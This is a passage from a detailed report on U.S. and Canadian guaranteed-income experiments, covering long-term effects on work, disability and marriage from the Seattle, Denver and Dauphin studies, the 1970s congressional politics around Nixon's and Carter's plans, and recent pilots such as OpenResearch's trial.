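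Forget compared Dauphin's residents with people of the same age and sex, from similar families, in other small communities in the province. Hospital stays in Dauphin fell by 8.5% relative to this group. The decline was largest for accidents and injuries and for mental health problems. Less financial stress or less dangerous work could plausibly explain these declines.

The comparison covers all of the town's residents, including the many who were never poor enough to receive payments. Suppose a third of residents lived in families that received payments and would otherwise have used hospitals as much as everyone else. If nobody else benefited, their hospital stays would have had to fall by about 25% to produce an 8.5% drop for the town, which is a very large effect for a modest income supplement. The town's drop would be easier to believe if poorer residents had used hospitals more to begin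 with, or if the program also helped their neighbors, for instance by reassuring families who might need it later.

The 8.5% drop in hospital use comes from a matched comparison, not a randomized one. Matching can make two groups alike in age and family type, but it can't rule out other changes in Dauphin during the same years, such as a new clinic or doctors becoming less willing to admit patients. If the town's hospital use was unusually high when the payments began, it might have fallen anyway. Although the records cover thousands of people, only one town had the program, so a statistical test that treats each resident as a separate case will overstate how certain the result is. One check would be to repeat the comparison for other Manitoba towns without the program and see how often a drop that large appears by chance.

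A town-wide program can still show effects that a lottery among scattered families would miss, such as changes in what neighbors consider normal. The Dauphin surveys may contain more evidence, because according to Riddell and Riddell nobody has digitized them.

### Finding the Seattle and Denver families without their names

Price and Song wanted to know what had happened to the Seattle and Denver families over the following four decades. The Social Security Administration had records of deaths, applications for disability benefits, and annual earnings from 1978 to 2013, but Price and Song knew of no surviving data file with the participants' names. A public file did list each person's birth date, sex and relationship to other family members.

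Price and Song searched Social Security and Washington State records for matching combinations of family members' birth dates. A single birth date is of little use, because roughly 10,000 children were born in the United States on a typical day in the 1960s. But few parents had one child on March 3, 1962, and another on August 19, 1965, and adding the parents' own birth dates can narrow the search to one family. To estimate how often a match would arise by coincidence, Price and Song repeated the search with deliberately shifted birth dates. They kept only matches that were at least 95% likely to be correct.

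This method works only for families with two or more children, and it found about half of them. The main sample has 2,280 adults and 5,658 children. Treated and control adults were equally easy to find, so the missing half makes the estimates less precise but does not obviously bias them.

### Lower earnings late in working life

*Online Appendix for “The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance”* (Price and Song, 2025) contains the most recent estimates. The table shows the difference between treated and control adults, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate about twice as large as its standard error is significant at the 5% level. Earnings are in 2013 dollars and cover ages 20 to 60.

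| Outcome | Both cities | Denver | Seattle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual earnings | −$1,761 (816) | −$1,765 (1,003) | −$1,469 (1,368) |
| Had any earnings in a given year | −3.3 points (1.4) | −2.9 points (1.8) | −3.7 points (2.0) |
| Ever applied for disability benefits | +6.3 points (2.0) | +5.6 points (2.8) | +7.0 points (2.8) |
| Ever received disability benefits | +2.2 points (1.9) | +1.0 points (2.7) | +3.4 points (2.7) |
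| Died | +1.4 points (2.0) | +2.8 points (2.6) | −0.2 points (2.9) |

The loss in earnings is about 7% of the average, and the rise in disability applications is about 20% of the average. Oddly, treated adults earned less during the experiment but about the same as the controls in the two years after it. The gap reappeared much later and was about $2,000 a year larger between ages 50 and 60 than before. A follow-up survey a year or two after the last payment would have missed this later gap.

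Savings alone can't explain the size of the loss in earnings, though Price and Song suggest that families saved some of the money and used it to retire a little earlier. Treated adults received about $2,700 a year in extra benefits for an average of three and a half years, or roughly $9,500. They earned $1,761 a year less, which comes to about $41,000 over the roughly 23 years of earnings data per person. Even after discounting later years, the 2017 draft put the loss at $3.04 for every extra dollar of benefits.

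Either the payments changed people's working lives in some other way, or the estimate is too high. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $160 to $3,360 a year. A loss near the low end would total less than $4,000, which savings could easily cover.

Some evidence suggests that people ended up in worse jobs. Among adults who had been out of work or on low wages before the experiment, those offered three years of payments later worked in occupations with lower prestige and less-educated workers than the controls did. Their jobs were also somewhat more physically demanding. Treated adults later filed more disability claims for muscle and bone disorders, but no more for mental disorders. They may have missed a chance at a better job while out of work, leaving them in physical work that was hard to continue into their fifties. In Denver alone, though, most of the occupational differences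 are smaller and not statistically significant.

The payments do not seem to have weakened the belief that people should work. In Denver, the treated and control groups had about the same general attitudes toward work. Across the two cities, treated men were slightly more likely than controls to agree that a household head who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect.

### How much Seattle's imbalance matters

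From January to September 1970, before anyone in Seattle had enrolled, adults in the city's future treatment group earned $1,449 less and worked 75 fewer hours than controls in the same assignment cells. In Denver, the gaps before enrollment were small and statistically insignificant.

This comparison uses the same calendar months for everyone, which helps with an unresolved question about Seattle. The two groups did differ before the payments, and the worst of the 1971 slump cannot be the reason. But the gap is only about $35 a month per adult in 1970 dollars, much less than the $159 for husbands and $47 for wives that Riddell and Riddell reported. Although the samples differ, since Price and Song include single mothers and leave out one-child families, such a large discrepancy makes it more likely that the bigger figures include some months of the slump.

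To deal with the imbalance, Price and Song adjusted for each person's earnings before the experiment, which reduced the estimated loss from $2,418 a year to $1,761. They also analyzed Denver separately, but they treat the combined sample as their main result because only about half the people in it were in Denver.

The estimated loss in earnings in Denver is almost the same as in the two cities combined, so Seattle does not seem to be driving the result. But the Denver estimate is less precise and is consistent with anything from a loss of $3,700 a year to a gain of $200. The evidence for an increase in disability applications is stronger, because the increase is statistically significant in Denver alone. Denver adults with a five-year guarantee were 12 percentage points more likely to apply than those with a three-year guarantee, as one would expect if the payments were the cause, but their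 earnings were no lower than the three-year group's.

The matching could also introduce a bias, because the search used children born after the experiment began and the payments might have affected how many children families had. When Price and Song left these births out, the estimated loss fell only slightly, to $1,612, but the increase in disability applications fell to 4.1 points. Neither estimate was then significant at the 5% level.

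Washington State's divorce records also let researchers track marriages for longer, though only for Seattle. By this measure, treated adults were 1 percentage point more likely to have separated or divorced. The margin of error is nearly 9 points either way, so this estimate does little to settle the older dispute.

### The children

Children in the treatment group earned $356 a year less as adults than children in the control group, with a standard error of $601. They were about as likely to work, apply for disability benefits, marry or divorce, and Price and Song could rule out an increase of more than 3 percentage points in disability applications. These results are evidence against the fear that a few years of cash would teach children to depend on the government.

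The result is less informative about whether the payments helped children. The data are compatible with a gain of up to about $820 a year. Over the 29 years of earnings observed for the average child, that would total nearly $24,000, more than the roughly $19,000 in extra benefits that a couple received. So the payments could have been a very good investment in children without this study detecting it.

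Some groups of children did show significant effects. Those born after the experiment began earned $2,855 a year less than controls, while Mexican American children earned $2,631 more. But the researchers tested four outcomes in 19 overlapping groups, so they would expect a few such results by chance.

### What the missing names cost

With a list of Social Security numbers, Price and Song could have followed nearly everyone, including the families with only one child. In Denver, the city where random assignment appears to have worked, they found 45% of the parents they looked for. Finding all of them would have cut the standard error for annual earnings from about $1,000 to about $670, which would have made a loss of $1,765 clearly significant.

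The matching also shows that the public file, which had been available to anyone, was never truly anonymous, because a family's birth dates can identify it almost as well as its name. The researchers left the confidential work to Social Security staff, who handled individual records on the agency's secure computers.

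## How the results were used in politics

Twice during the 1970s, results from the experiments came out while Congress was debating a national guaranteed income. In 1970 the Nixon administration published early New Jersey data to show that its plan would not stop people from working. In 1978 the finding on marriage from Seattle and Denver reached the Senate while it was considering President Carter's plan. Coyle and Wildavsky, in *Social Experimentation in the Face of Formidable Fables*, credit Daniel Patrick Moynihan with persuading Nixon to propose a guaranteed income. In 1978 Moynihan also chaired the Senate subcommittee that heard the evidence against a guaranteed income.

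### The Family Assistance Plan and a rushed report

Nixon announced his Family Assistance Plan on television in August 1969, a year after the first payments in Trenton. It was an NIT for families with children. A family of four with no earnings would receive $1,600 a year. The family could earn $720 before its payment fell, and each further dollar of earnings would reduce the payment by 50 cents, so payments would stop when earnings reached $3,920. Unlike the experiments, the plan required most adults who could work to accept a suitable job or training, or lose part of the family's benefit.

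By January 1970 the House Ways and Means Committee was finishing its work on the bill, and OEO wanted to give it evidence. Someone at the agency had written that there was no sign of "precipitous decreases" in work among New Jersey recipients. Moynihan, counsellor to the president, replied, "Is there evidence of non-precipitous decreases?" in a January 29 memo to John Wilson, OEO's new head of research (White House, 1970). Moynihan was the plan's main advocate inside the White House.

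Moynihan was angrier about another gap. He wrote that OEO had spent a fortune on poverty research and learned nothing about why poor families broke up, because one research director after another had avoided the subject. The experiments later changed his mind on this question.

At about the same time, OEO asked the University of Wisconsin's Institute for Research on Poverty, which ran the New Jersey experiment with the research firm Mathematica, for its first results. Watts (1970), in *Adjusted and Extended Preliminary Results from the Urban Graduated Work Incentive Experiment*, reported that the researchers had two weeks, but they had not yet planned an analysis and the data system they were building needed at least two more months. They recruited a large group to code questionnaires by hand over a weekend, punched the answers onto cards and carried the cards from Princeton to Wisconsin.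 They found errors but had no time to correct them, and a week later they took the tables to Washington to draft the report.

Levine and colleagues say the administration pressed for the findings long before the experimenters were ready, to help its cause in Congress. Watts wrote of a deadline "forced upon us", though he also thought researchers owed the public an answer when nobody else had better data.

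OEO published its report on February 18, and the U.S. Congress reprinted it in a hearing record later that year. The report covered 509 families from Trenton, Paterson and Passaic, out of the 1,359 then in the experiment, and followed them for nine months to a year. OEO cautiously claimed that fears of "extreme, unusual, or unanticipated responses" in work were unfounded. It also claimed, more boldly, that work effort had not declined and that there was even an indication it had increased.

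The bolder claim rested on a single comparison, in which earnings had risen in 53% of treated families and 43% of control families. This is a poor measure of work, because it ignores how much each family's earnings changed and whether the change came from longer hours or better pay. The comparison also included only 316 of the 509 families, because the rest had left or had not given usable answers about their earnings. With only 232 treated and 84 control families, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 12 points in either direction.

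OEO's other evidence was even weaker. One chart showed the monthly income of treated families rising from $340 to $381 but included no control group. OEO said the chart covered all 364 treated families, but Watts explained that it covered only those in Paterson and Passaic. The income figures also included the experimental payments, which rise when earnings fall, so the chart would have hidden part of any reduction in work. OEO also argued that payments would not reduce work, citing interviews in which 65% of participants said they hoped for a better job and 60% said they were willing to work two jobs.

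### How Watts revised the results

By June, Watts had corrected the errors and added a full year of data for Paterson and Passaic. He then compared several ways of counting the same families.

| Version | Families | Earnings rose: control | Earnings rose: treated | Earnings fell: control | Earnings fell: treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February report | 316 | 43% | 53% | 31% | 29% |
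| Most missing earnings counted as zero | 493 | 31% | 43% | 44% | 38% |
| Full year, dropouts removed, changes of $25 a week or more | 401 | 34% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Full year, dropouts removed, changes of $15 a week or more | 400 | 41% | 43% | 30% | 29% |

With the better data, the apparent increase in work almost disappeared. Average weekly earnings also rose by similar amounts in the two groups, 7.4% in treated families and 6.6% in control families.

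The only statistically significant difference is in the second row, which is also the least trustworthy. To keep nearly everyone in the sample, the researchers recorded zero earnings for most people who had not answered, including those who had left the study. Because 27% of control families had left, compared with 16% of treated families, more control families wrongly appeared to have lost all their earnings. The researchers had a version of this row in February but gave OEO the weaker result to be conservative.

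Watts concluded that there was no convincing evidence of any difference between the two groups, and that only large effects would have shown up in such weak data. That was a fair reading, since the margin of error in the third row, on the share of families whose earnings rose, is still more than 10 percentage points. But he ended his paper with a more quotable sentence, saying that the experiment had produced no evidence that an NIT would cause large reductions in earnings. A reader could easily take this to mean that the reductions were small, when the data could not yet show their size.

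One of his tables showed an early sign of the effect on wives, but he did not comment on it. The share of control families with a working spouse rose from 10% to 23% during the first year, while the share of treated families rose only from 15% to 16%. With only 106 control families, chance could explain some of the gap, but the final New Jersey results also showed wives working substantially less.

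The marriage figures in the same paper show how easily a few cases could change such early numbers. OEO had reported that the share of families with a husband present fell by nine percentage points in the treatment group and six in the control group. Watts found that 6.3% of husbands in each group had left through desertion, separation or divorce. The treatment group had lost more husbands because five had died, compared with none in the control group.

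OEO published a second set of early results in May 1971, from 1,075 families in all five cities. It again put earnings first, reporting no significant decline. Several pages later, it reported that couples on the payments were working about five hours a week less than controls, a significant reduction of 12%. OEO explained how earnings had held up despite the shorter hours by pointing to hourly pay, which had risen 20% among treated families and 8% among controls. It suggested that the cash had allowed people to hold out for better jobs. Watts suspected that treated families had only learned to report their pay before deductions, in which case the payments had not led to better jobs.

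### How the Senate and the auditors responded

The House passed the Family Assistance Plan in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee stopped it. After three days of hearings that spring, the committee's staff wrote in *H.R. 16311, The Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970) that the bill had "many defects", and the committee sent it back to the administration for revision. The objections had little to do with the New Jersey experiment. Senator John Williams of Delaware showed, without needing experimental results, that some families would become poorer by earning more, because they would lose food stamps, Medicaid and public housing as well as cash.

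Russell Long, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, wrote in a February 1972 committee print that no results were yet available on the effects of any of the experiments, although the print reproduced three preliminary reports from New Jersey. He complained that every experiment with payments to individuals tested a guaranteed income and none tested a work-based alternative. He also praised the federal health and welfare department for recognizing that careful research had to come before Congress adopted a guaranteed income.

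In the background paper that Long quoted, however, the department's staff argued that the experiments were "not necessary to justify" the plan, because the failings of existing welfare were obvious, and that the results would help later governments adjust its terms. Long used their argument for research to justify delaying the plan. He was right that the results were incomplete, and the administration had invited his argument by publishing them to support its bill. The staff had also warned in the paper against releasing partial findings, because publicity might make families feel special and behave differently.

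In its 1981 review, GAO noted that OEO had drawn sharp criticism for the 1970 release, and wrote that later findings had disproved the early results. Later findings did disprove OEO's suggestion that recipients were working more, but its cautious claim that there would be no extreme response is consistent with the final estimates.

### The marriage finding and Carter's plan

Carter proposed his Program for Better Jobs and Income in 1977. It combined an income guarantee with a work requirement and a large number of public service jobs. GAO estimated that it would have a gross cost of $31.1 billion and give cash to 25 million people. One of the program's stated goals was to promote family stability. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), under Secretary Joseph Califano, had largely designed the program and was also responsible for the Seattle and Denver experiments.

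By then the researchers in Seattle and Denver had evidence that payments did the opposite. In June 1976 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the contractor that ran the experiments, circulated a memorandum on the first 18 months, concluding that the payments had increased the rate at which couples separated. In a second memorandum in August, covering two years, SRI found the increase among white and Black couples but not Hispanic ones. SRI's sociologists presented the finding at their profession's annual meeting in 1977 and published it in a leading journal that year.

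HEW officials did not mention the finding on family breakup when they testified to the House on Carter's plan in September 1977. The department first reported it in January 1978, in a few sentences of an annual summary of its research. Moynihan's subcommittee then held hearings between February and May, which are recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Welfare Reform Proposals* (1978). According to GAO, a HEW official raised the subject there only when answering a question, and said that families who received cash broke up "as much, if not more" than other families. This considerably understated SRI's interim results, which showed an increase of about 44%.

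Critics suspected that HEW had kept quiet to protect its bill. Moynihan asked GAO to investigate. In 1981 GAO concluded that the department had been "tardy and incomplete" in disclosing the finding, but blamed weak management rather than intent. HEW had no procedure for sending important results to senior officials or to Congress, and some of the officials who testified may not have known about this one. The department later began to require short summaries of every contractor's report and to refer them automatically to senior staff.

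HEW accepted that there had been problems with disclosure but thought the verdict unfair. It argued that the finding was tentative and needed a long review. GAO agreed that the finding was questionable but said policymakers should have heard about it anyway, with suitable warnings.

OEO took about three weeks to publish a welcome result in 1970, while HEW took 19 months to mention an unwelcome one. Weak management explains HEW's delay as a whole better than a cover-up does. HEW was slow with nearly everything. Its interim report on work in Seattle and Denver stayed in draft for about two years because officials could not decide what to cover and had nobody free to finish it. The summary of the rural experiment came out three years after fieldwork ended. SRI was also free to publish what it liked, which would have made a cover-up hard to sustain. But weak management does not explain why the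 official who finally answered the question in February 1978 played the result down.

### The hearings of November 1978

Moynihan held three more days of hearings in November, after Carter's bill had stalled. In September, *National Review* had printed a letter in which he called the guaranteed income "calamitous" and said that it increased family breakup by some 70 percent.

His opening statement, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978), was more careful. He was the only senator present when the hearings opened, and he said he had chosen a time when no bill was pending so that the examination could be open-minded. He said the evidence from the spring suggested that a guaranteed income might weaken families rather than strengthen them, and that it produced "substantial reductions" in work. He and his allies had expected very different results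 ten years earlier, he said, and "must now be prepared to entertain the possibility that we were wrong". He acknowledged that the implications might prove less serious than they seemed.

Moynihan saw "substantial reductions" in work and HEW did not consider the reductions large, but they were describing much the same estimates. Whether the reductions count as substantial depends on what a person hoped for. Moynihan had hoped that a guaranteed income would encourage people to work more than they did under welfare. Most economists had expected a reduction from the start and were relieved that it was no larger.

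Robert Spiegelman, who directed the Seattle and Denver experiments, testified on the first day of the hearings. GAO quotes an SRI representative there, almost certainly Spiegelman, since he was the only SRI witness on the published list. The representative said that the researchers could have presented the marriage finding as early as December 1976, but "we were not asked to appear". GAO also quotes SRI's project leader as admitting that a different design would have measured effects on marriage better, because the whole process of choosing families had been designed to measure effects on work.

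The Stanford economist John Cogan, another witness that day, had recently reanalyzed the New Jersey data for the RAND Corporation. He found a much larger reduction in work than the original analysts had, but his estimate covered only white husbands who drew payments. The original figures were intent-to-treat estimates, which also include people who were offered payments but drew none, so the two are not directly comparable. A legislator who wants to know how recipients would behave needs an estimate like Cogan's, although it is harder to produce reliably.

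Henry Aaron, the assistant secretary who oversaw HEW's research, appeared on the last day with his deputy Michael Barth. One of them told the subcommittee that the experiments had persuaded the administration to add jobs to its program rather than propose cash alone. If so, the research had improved the bill, but GAO doubted that the experiments had led to this decision. A Harvard case study based on interviews with officials traced the jobs to the Labor Department, which had insisted on them over the objections of HEW staff who preferred an NIT. The economists who built HEW's cost model also wrote that a large jobs program was already under serious consideration when they began. The Labor Department, commenting on GAO's report, said that GAO had underrated the experiments' influence.

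Jodie Allen, the Labor Department's witness, tried to shift the discussion from incentives to jobs. She pointed out that about 65% of low-income families with children had at least one worker in 1975, and argued that even the best incentives would do no good if there were no jobs.

Before the hearings, the Senate Finance Committee published a volume of research for its members, with a chapter on the work and marriage effects in Seattle and Denver. Long, who still chaired the full committee and also sat on Moynihan's subcommittee, now had the results he had said were missing in 1972, and they supported the position he had taken before there were any results.

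### In the press and in books

Widerquist reviewed the newspaper coverage that followed the hearings. Headlines treated the link between the income plan and less work as a surprise, though it had been expected. The *Rocky Mountain News* wrote that an NIT "saps the recipients' desire to work". Senator William Armstrong of Colorado called the idea an acknowledged failure. The *Seattle Times* understood the results fairly well, but still concluded that any fall in work was enough to cast doubt on the plan. The columnist Carl Rowan could not see why the government had spent so much to learn that people work less when it pays them to stay home.

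Much of the press reported that work had fallen but not by how much, so its readers could not tell whether husbands were working two hours less a week or had quit their jobs.

Conservative writers paid more attention to the size of the estimates and cited the largest ones. Martin Anderson, a former Nixon aide who had opposed the Family Assistance Plan, argued in *Welfare* (1978) that short trials understated the response. He warned that a permanent guarantee might cut the work of low-income people by as much as half. That is far more than the experiments found, even among families with a five-year guarantee, though short trials may well understate the response.

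George Gilder, in *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), used the marriage finding to argue that welfare makes poor husbands feel unnecessary to their families. Charles Murray devoted a chapter of *Losing Ground* (1984) to the experiments. He reported that husbands in Seattle and Denver worked 9% less, wives 20% less, and young men who did not yet head a family 43% less. The last figure was the most alarming to Murray, who believed that welfare kept young men from settling into steady work. But that figure came from a fairly small group, and across all the experiments, extra schooling made up for nearly all of the work that young people gave up.

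Gilder and Murray both wrote before anyone had published a challenge to the marriage finding. By the 1986 conference, Munnell could report that reanalysis gave "no consistent and reliable support" to the large reported increases in family breakup. But GAO had already found in 1981 that Congress was losing interest in guaranteed income plans, so the correction came too late to affect a vote.

### Did the evidence change the outcome?

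Gilbert Steiner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The Futility of Family Policy* (1981) that the marriage finding turned key politicians against a guaranteed income. Moynihan fits this description well. He had promoted a guaranteed income under Nixon and had cared about family breakup for longer than almost anyone in Washington. Because he chaired the subcommittee that a bill would have to pass through, a finding that changed his mind could matter a great deal even if it persuaded no one else.

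But guaranteed income bills had been failing for years before the marriage finding. The Senate rejected three versions of Nixon's plan between 1970 and 1972, when the only published results were favorable. A congressional subcommittee developed another plan in 1974, and HEW drafted one that never reached Congress. GAO blames the early failures mainly on the fear that people would stop working, and says cost became the overriding problem for Carter's bill. GAO (1978) reviewed that bill and warned that it might cost more than the administration estimated, do little to improve work incentives and be hard to carry out.

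Favorable results had little political effect on HEW's 1974 plan. The department's analysts concluded from the New Jersey and rural experiments that the plan was unlikely to reduce work by much, and that public concern seemed "much exaggerated". HEW still added a work requirement to calm the public and Congress.

Polls collected by Coyle and Wildavsky suggest why. In May 1968, before the first payment in New Jersey, Gallup asked about a plan to guarantee a family of four $3,200 a year, and 58% of respondents opposed it. In the same month, 78% favored guaranteeing enough work to earn that amount. The sums were the same and the experiments had no results yet, so many people seem to have objected to the government paying people who could work but did not, regardless of how many there were. Yet when Gallup asked about Nixon's "new welfare proposals" in August 1969, without mentioning a guarantee,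 65% had a favorable opinion.

Coyle and Wildavsky conclude that the Family Assistance Plan failed because it could not satisfy groups with different ideas of what poor people are owed. Conservatives disliked giving cash without supervision, while many social workers and welfare activists thought the $1,600 minimum was too low and the work requirement oppressive. The National Welfare Rights Organization, the main group representing welfare recipients, fought the plan. Most of its members lived in northern states whose benefits were already higher than the new federal minimum.

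Moynihan told his subcommittee that the lack of solid research had been "in no small measure responsible" for the stalemate over Nixon's plan. But the stalemate continued after the government spent more than $100 million on research, which is hard to reconcile with his explanation.

Widerquist blames the failure partly on poor communication, arguing that researchers did not explain the limits of their results to Congress and that most people outside the field never understood them. The newspaper coverage supports his view, but better explanations might not have saved the plan. People who oppose any payment to those who choose not to work will not change their minds when they learn that husbands cut their hours by 6% rather than 30%.

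GAO judged that Congress would probably have considered much the same proposals in the 1970s without the experiments, but that support would have fallen faster if the reductions in work had been far larger. Both judgments seem right, and they suggest that the evidence had a limited effect. Because the reductions were modest, supporters could keep proposing guaranteed incomes, but the finding did not win them enough votes. They then lost their best-placed ally, Moynihan, over the marriage finding. Carter's bill was already in serious trouble over its cost and would probably have failed anyway, but Moynihan's change of heart made it harder for anyone to try again.

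### What survived

The most important proposal to survive was Supplemental Security Income, which guarantees an income to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. Congress passed it in 1972. It began as one title of the Family Assistance Plan, as Moynihan pointed out at his own hearing when he interrupted Allen to correct people "who think we never get anywhere". Its passage also supports the reading of the polls, because most of the people it covers are not expected to work.

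The experiments' clearest direct effect was on paperwork. AFDC officials based payments on families' predictions of their income over the next three to six months, and few families reported changes. In the experiments, families reported their income monthly, so staff could base each payment on what the family had actually earned. HEW used New Jersey data to estimate that monthly reporting could cut AFDC overpayments by 10% to 16%. It began testing the method in Colorado in 1976, and early results pointed to savings of 4% on AFDC benefits. By 1981 several states required monthly reports.

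The experiments also provided the first good data on how much poor families' incomes vary from month to month. In a sample of 100 two-parent families in Seattle, 19 would have qualified for payments based on their annual income, and another 23 would have qualified if officials had looked at each month separately. Under Nixon's original plan, a family of four that earned $3,920 evenly over the year would have received nothing, but a family that earned it all in six months would have received about $800 if each month counted separately. According to HEW, the Ways and Means Committee used the experiments' data when it chose an accounting period for its 1971 bill.

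HEW used the Seattle and Denver estimates of how payments affected work in a computer model that predicted the cost of welfare plans. The other experiments were too small to be useful for this. The Congressional Budget Office and the Labor Department also used the model, so even legislators who never read a report on the experiments were debating cost figures based partly on their results.

Long's alternative outlasted Nixon's and Carter's plans. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *President's Statement for Principles of Welfare Reform* (1977), he drafted a "work bonus" in 1972 that would have supplemented the wages of low-paid workers and given nothing to people without earnings. Congress enacted a version of it in 1975 as the Earned Income Tax Credit. None of the five experiments had tested a similar program.

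## Recent guaranteed income trials and their rival summaries

Between 2017 and 2025, at least 122 pilot programs paid Americans a guaranteed income, as Corinth and Mayhew found in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). The pilots paid $481 million to about 41,000 people.

The pilots have not settled whether guaranteed income reduces work. Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, found that the average effect on employment was close to zero, but that the largest trials reduced it. Seven months later, the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reviewed many of the same pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment. Both reviews drew on a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which measured work far more carefully than the rest.

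### How OpenResearch ran its trial

OpenResearch studied 3,000 low-income adults in and around Dallas and Chicago. For three years, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had argued in 2016 that new technology might make a basic income necessary, helped pay for the study. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* in July 2024 and revised their estimates in January 2026.

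Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the payments were worth about 40% of it. The organizers left out people who received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing, because the cash could have made them lose that help. Illinois passed a law that let participants keep their food assistance, Medicaid and other benefits.

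The design avoided several problems of the 1970s experiments. Everyone had the same one-in-three chance of the large payment, so a simple comparison of the two groups is fair. The researchers also accepted an assignment only if the groups were alike on a wide range of traits. They drew the lottery only after everyone had enrolled and received $50 a month for a while, so they could see who had stopped answering surveys and balance the groups on that too.

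About 97% of participants answered the main survey after 18 months of payments and 96% after 30 months, when the response rates of the two groups differed by only 3.2 percentage points. The researchers filed their analysis plan in advance and adjusted their significance tests for the large number of outcomes. They also asked participants for permission to follow them in government records for 30 years, and 87.5% agreed to share such records. Later researchers should therefore not have to find these families by matching birth dates, as Price and Song did for Seattle and Denver.

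The trial overlapped with the pandemic. Enrollment began in October 2019 and moved from home visits to the telephone in March 2020, and the large payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023. The researchers had planned to give later surveys more weight, so the main results give 70% of the weight to mid-2023 and 30% to mid-2022. By then vaccines were widely available and most emergency aid had ended, but these were still unusual years because prices and the wages of low-paid workers were rising quickly.

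### What people did with the money and the time

The table gives the main estimates from the January 2026 revision. "Combined" estimates use employers' payroll reports to state unemployment insurance agencies where the researchers could match them, and survey answers for people who had not agreed to share their records.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the payments | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
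| Has a job (combined) | 63% | −4.1 points | 1.7 |
| Has a job (surveys only) | 74% | −2.3 points | 1.2 |
| Has a job (payroll records only) | 61% | −6.6 points | 2.0 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Hours per week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| Wages and salary per year (combined) | $22,000 | −$1,600 | $900 |
| Household income per year, without the payments | $48,200 | −$4,300 | $1,000 |

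The effect on employment is reasonably secure, but the effect on participants' own earnings is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for wages and salary runs from a loss of about $3,400 a year to a gain of about $200. Vivalt and colleagues' preferred figure, a loss of $1,800, also includes small changes in other income.

The researchers prefer an estimate of $3,200 for the loss in household income, rather than the $4,300 in the table. People seem to forget some of their income when they give one number for all of it, and participants' answers to such a question had exaggerated the loss in their own income. The researchers therefore scaled down the household figure in the same proportion, which is a sensible but rough correction. The lower figure implies that households gave up 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar they received. Couples in Seattle and Denver gave up much more,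 two-thirds of each extra dollar, under an NIT, which also lowered their reward for working.

Most of the reduction came from people not working, rather than working shorter hours. Time diaries that participants filled in on a phone app, in 15-minute steps, showed about 1.4 fewer hours of work a week. Most of the freed time went to leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise, job search or self-improvement.

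Treated people took longer to find work, with spells out of work averaging 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. Advocates had hoped that cash would let people wait for better jobs, but treated people's jobs were no better on 35 measures of quality. Their hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. They were more interested in starting a business but not significantly more likely to start one, although the data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. The cash had no significant effect on education. People in their twenties seemed to reduce work more and study more, but that result is only suggestive.

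Life satisfaction rose in the first year but returned to the control group's level by the second. Marriage and divorce rates did not change. People in the treatment group were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, similar to the rise in disability claims among Seattle and Denver parents decades after their experiment. In this trial, the difference was no longer significant in the last survey, and it may only mean that more people had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis.

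Much of the money is hard to trace. Reported spending rose by $284 a month, or 30 cents per extra dollar received, and lost household income accounts for another 28 cents. Savings hardly changed. About 44 cents remain unexplained, and the researchers attribute most of that to spending that people forgot to report.

The treated group began to catch up toward the end of the trial. After the payments stopped, its employment and earnings were still lower in the payroll records, but the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Before seeing the results, a group of economists had predicted the effect on work fairly accurately but expected more benefit to wages and education.

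### Why payroll records gave a larger effect

In the 1970s experiments, some of the reductions in work looked smaller in employers' records than in participants' own reports. OpenResearch's participants had no reason to hide earnings, because their payments did not depend on them, and in that trial payroll records showed a larger reduction than surveys did. Pathways to Work, a federal review of employment programs that gave the trial its highest rating, reports both sets of estimates. At 18 months, the estimated effect on employment was −0.4 percentage points in the surveys and −3.7 in the payroll records. At 30 months, the estimates were −2.9 and −7.0.

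The payroll records may differ from the surveys because they cover only about two-thirds of participants, and those people may have responded more strongly to the payments. Some people who had left a job may also have been reluctant to tell researchers connected with the program that was paying them, although nobody has shown this. A move into gig or contract work, which payroll records miss, probably does not explain the gap, because the surveys showed no sign of such a move.

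The federal review and the 2026 revision give similar employment estimates from the payroll records but different earnings estimates. The review used a 2025 version of the paper and lists losses of $826 and $1,141 a quarter, or roughly $3,300 to $4,600 a year. The 2026 revision gives a loss of $1,700 a year from the same kind of records. The size of the effect on earnings is therefore much less settled than its direction.

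The gap between surveys and records matters even more for the other pilots, because almost all of them relied on surveys alone. OpenResearch's combined estimate is 1.8 points lower than its survey estimate. If the other pilots' survey estimates were too high by a similar amount, an average increase of 0.8 points would be a decrease of about one point.

### Two readings of the same pilots

Corinth and Mayhew analyzed 30 of the 122 pilots. Of the 122, 52 had published results for individuals, 35 of those 52 had assigned payments at random, and 30 of those 35 had reported whether people had a job. For each of the 30, they used the effect on the share of people employed when the payments ended, counting part-time work, self-employment and gig work as jobs. If a pilot had no published estimate, they usually calculated one by subtracting the control group's change in employment from the treatment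 group's.

The average effect was an increase of 0.8 percentage points, and the median was a decrease of 0.5 points. Effects ranged from a 20-point increase in Denver to a 19-point decrease in Montgomery County, Maryland. But the four trials with treatment groups of more than 500 people, which had 55% of all treated participants, showed an average decrease of 3.2 points.

| Trial | Treated | Control | Total paid per person | Effect on share employed |
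| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | 4,992 | $12,000 | −4 points |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | 730 | $2,700 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 | 2,000 | $36,000 | −4.1 points |
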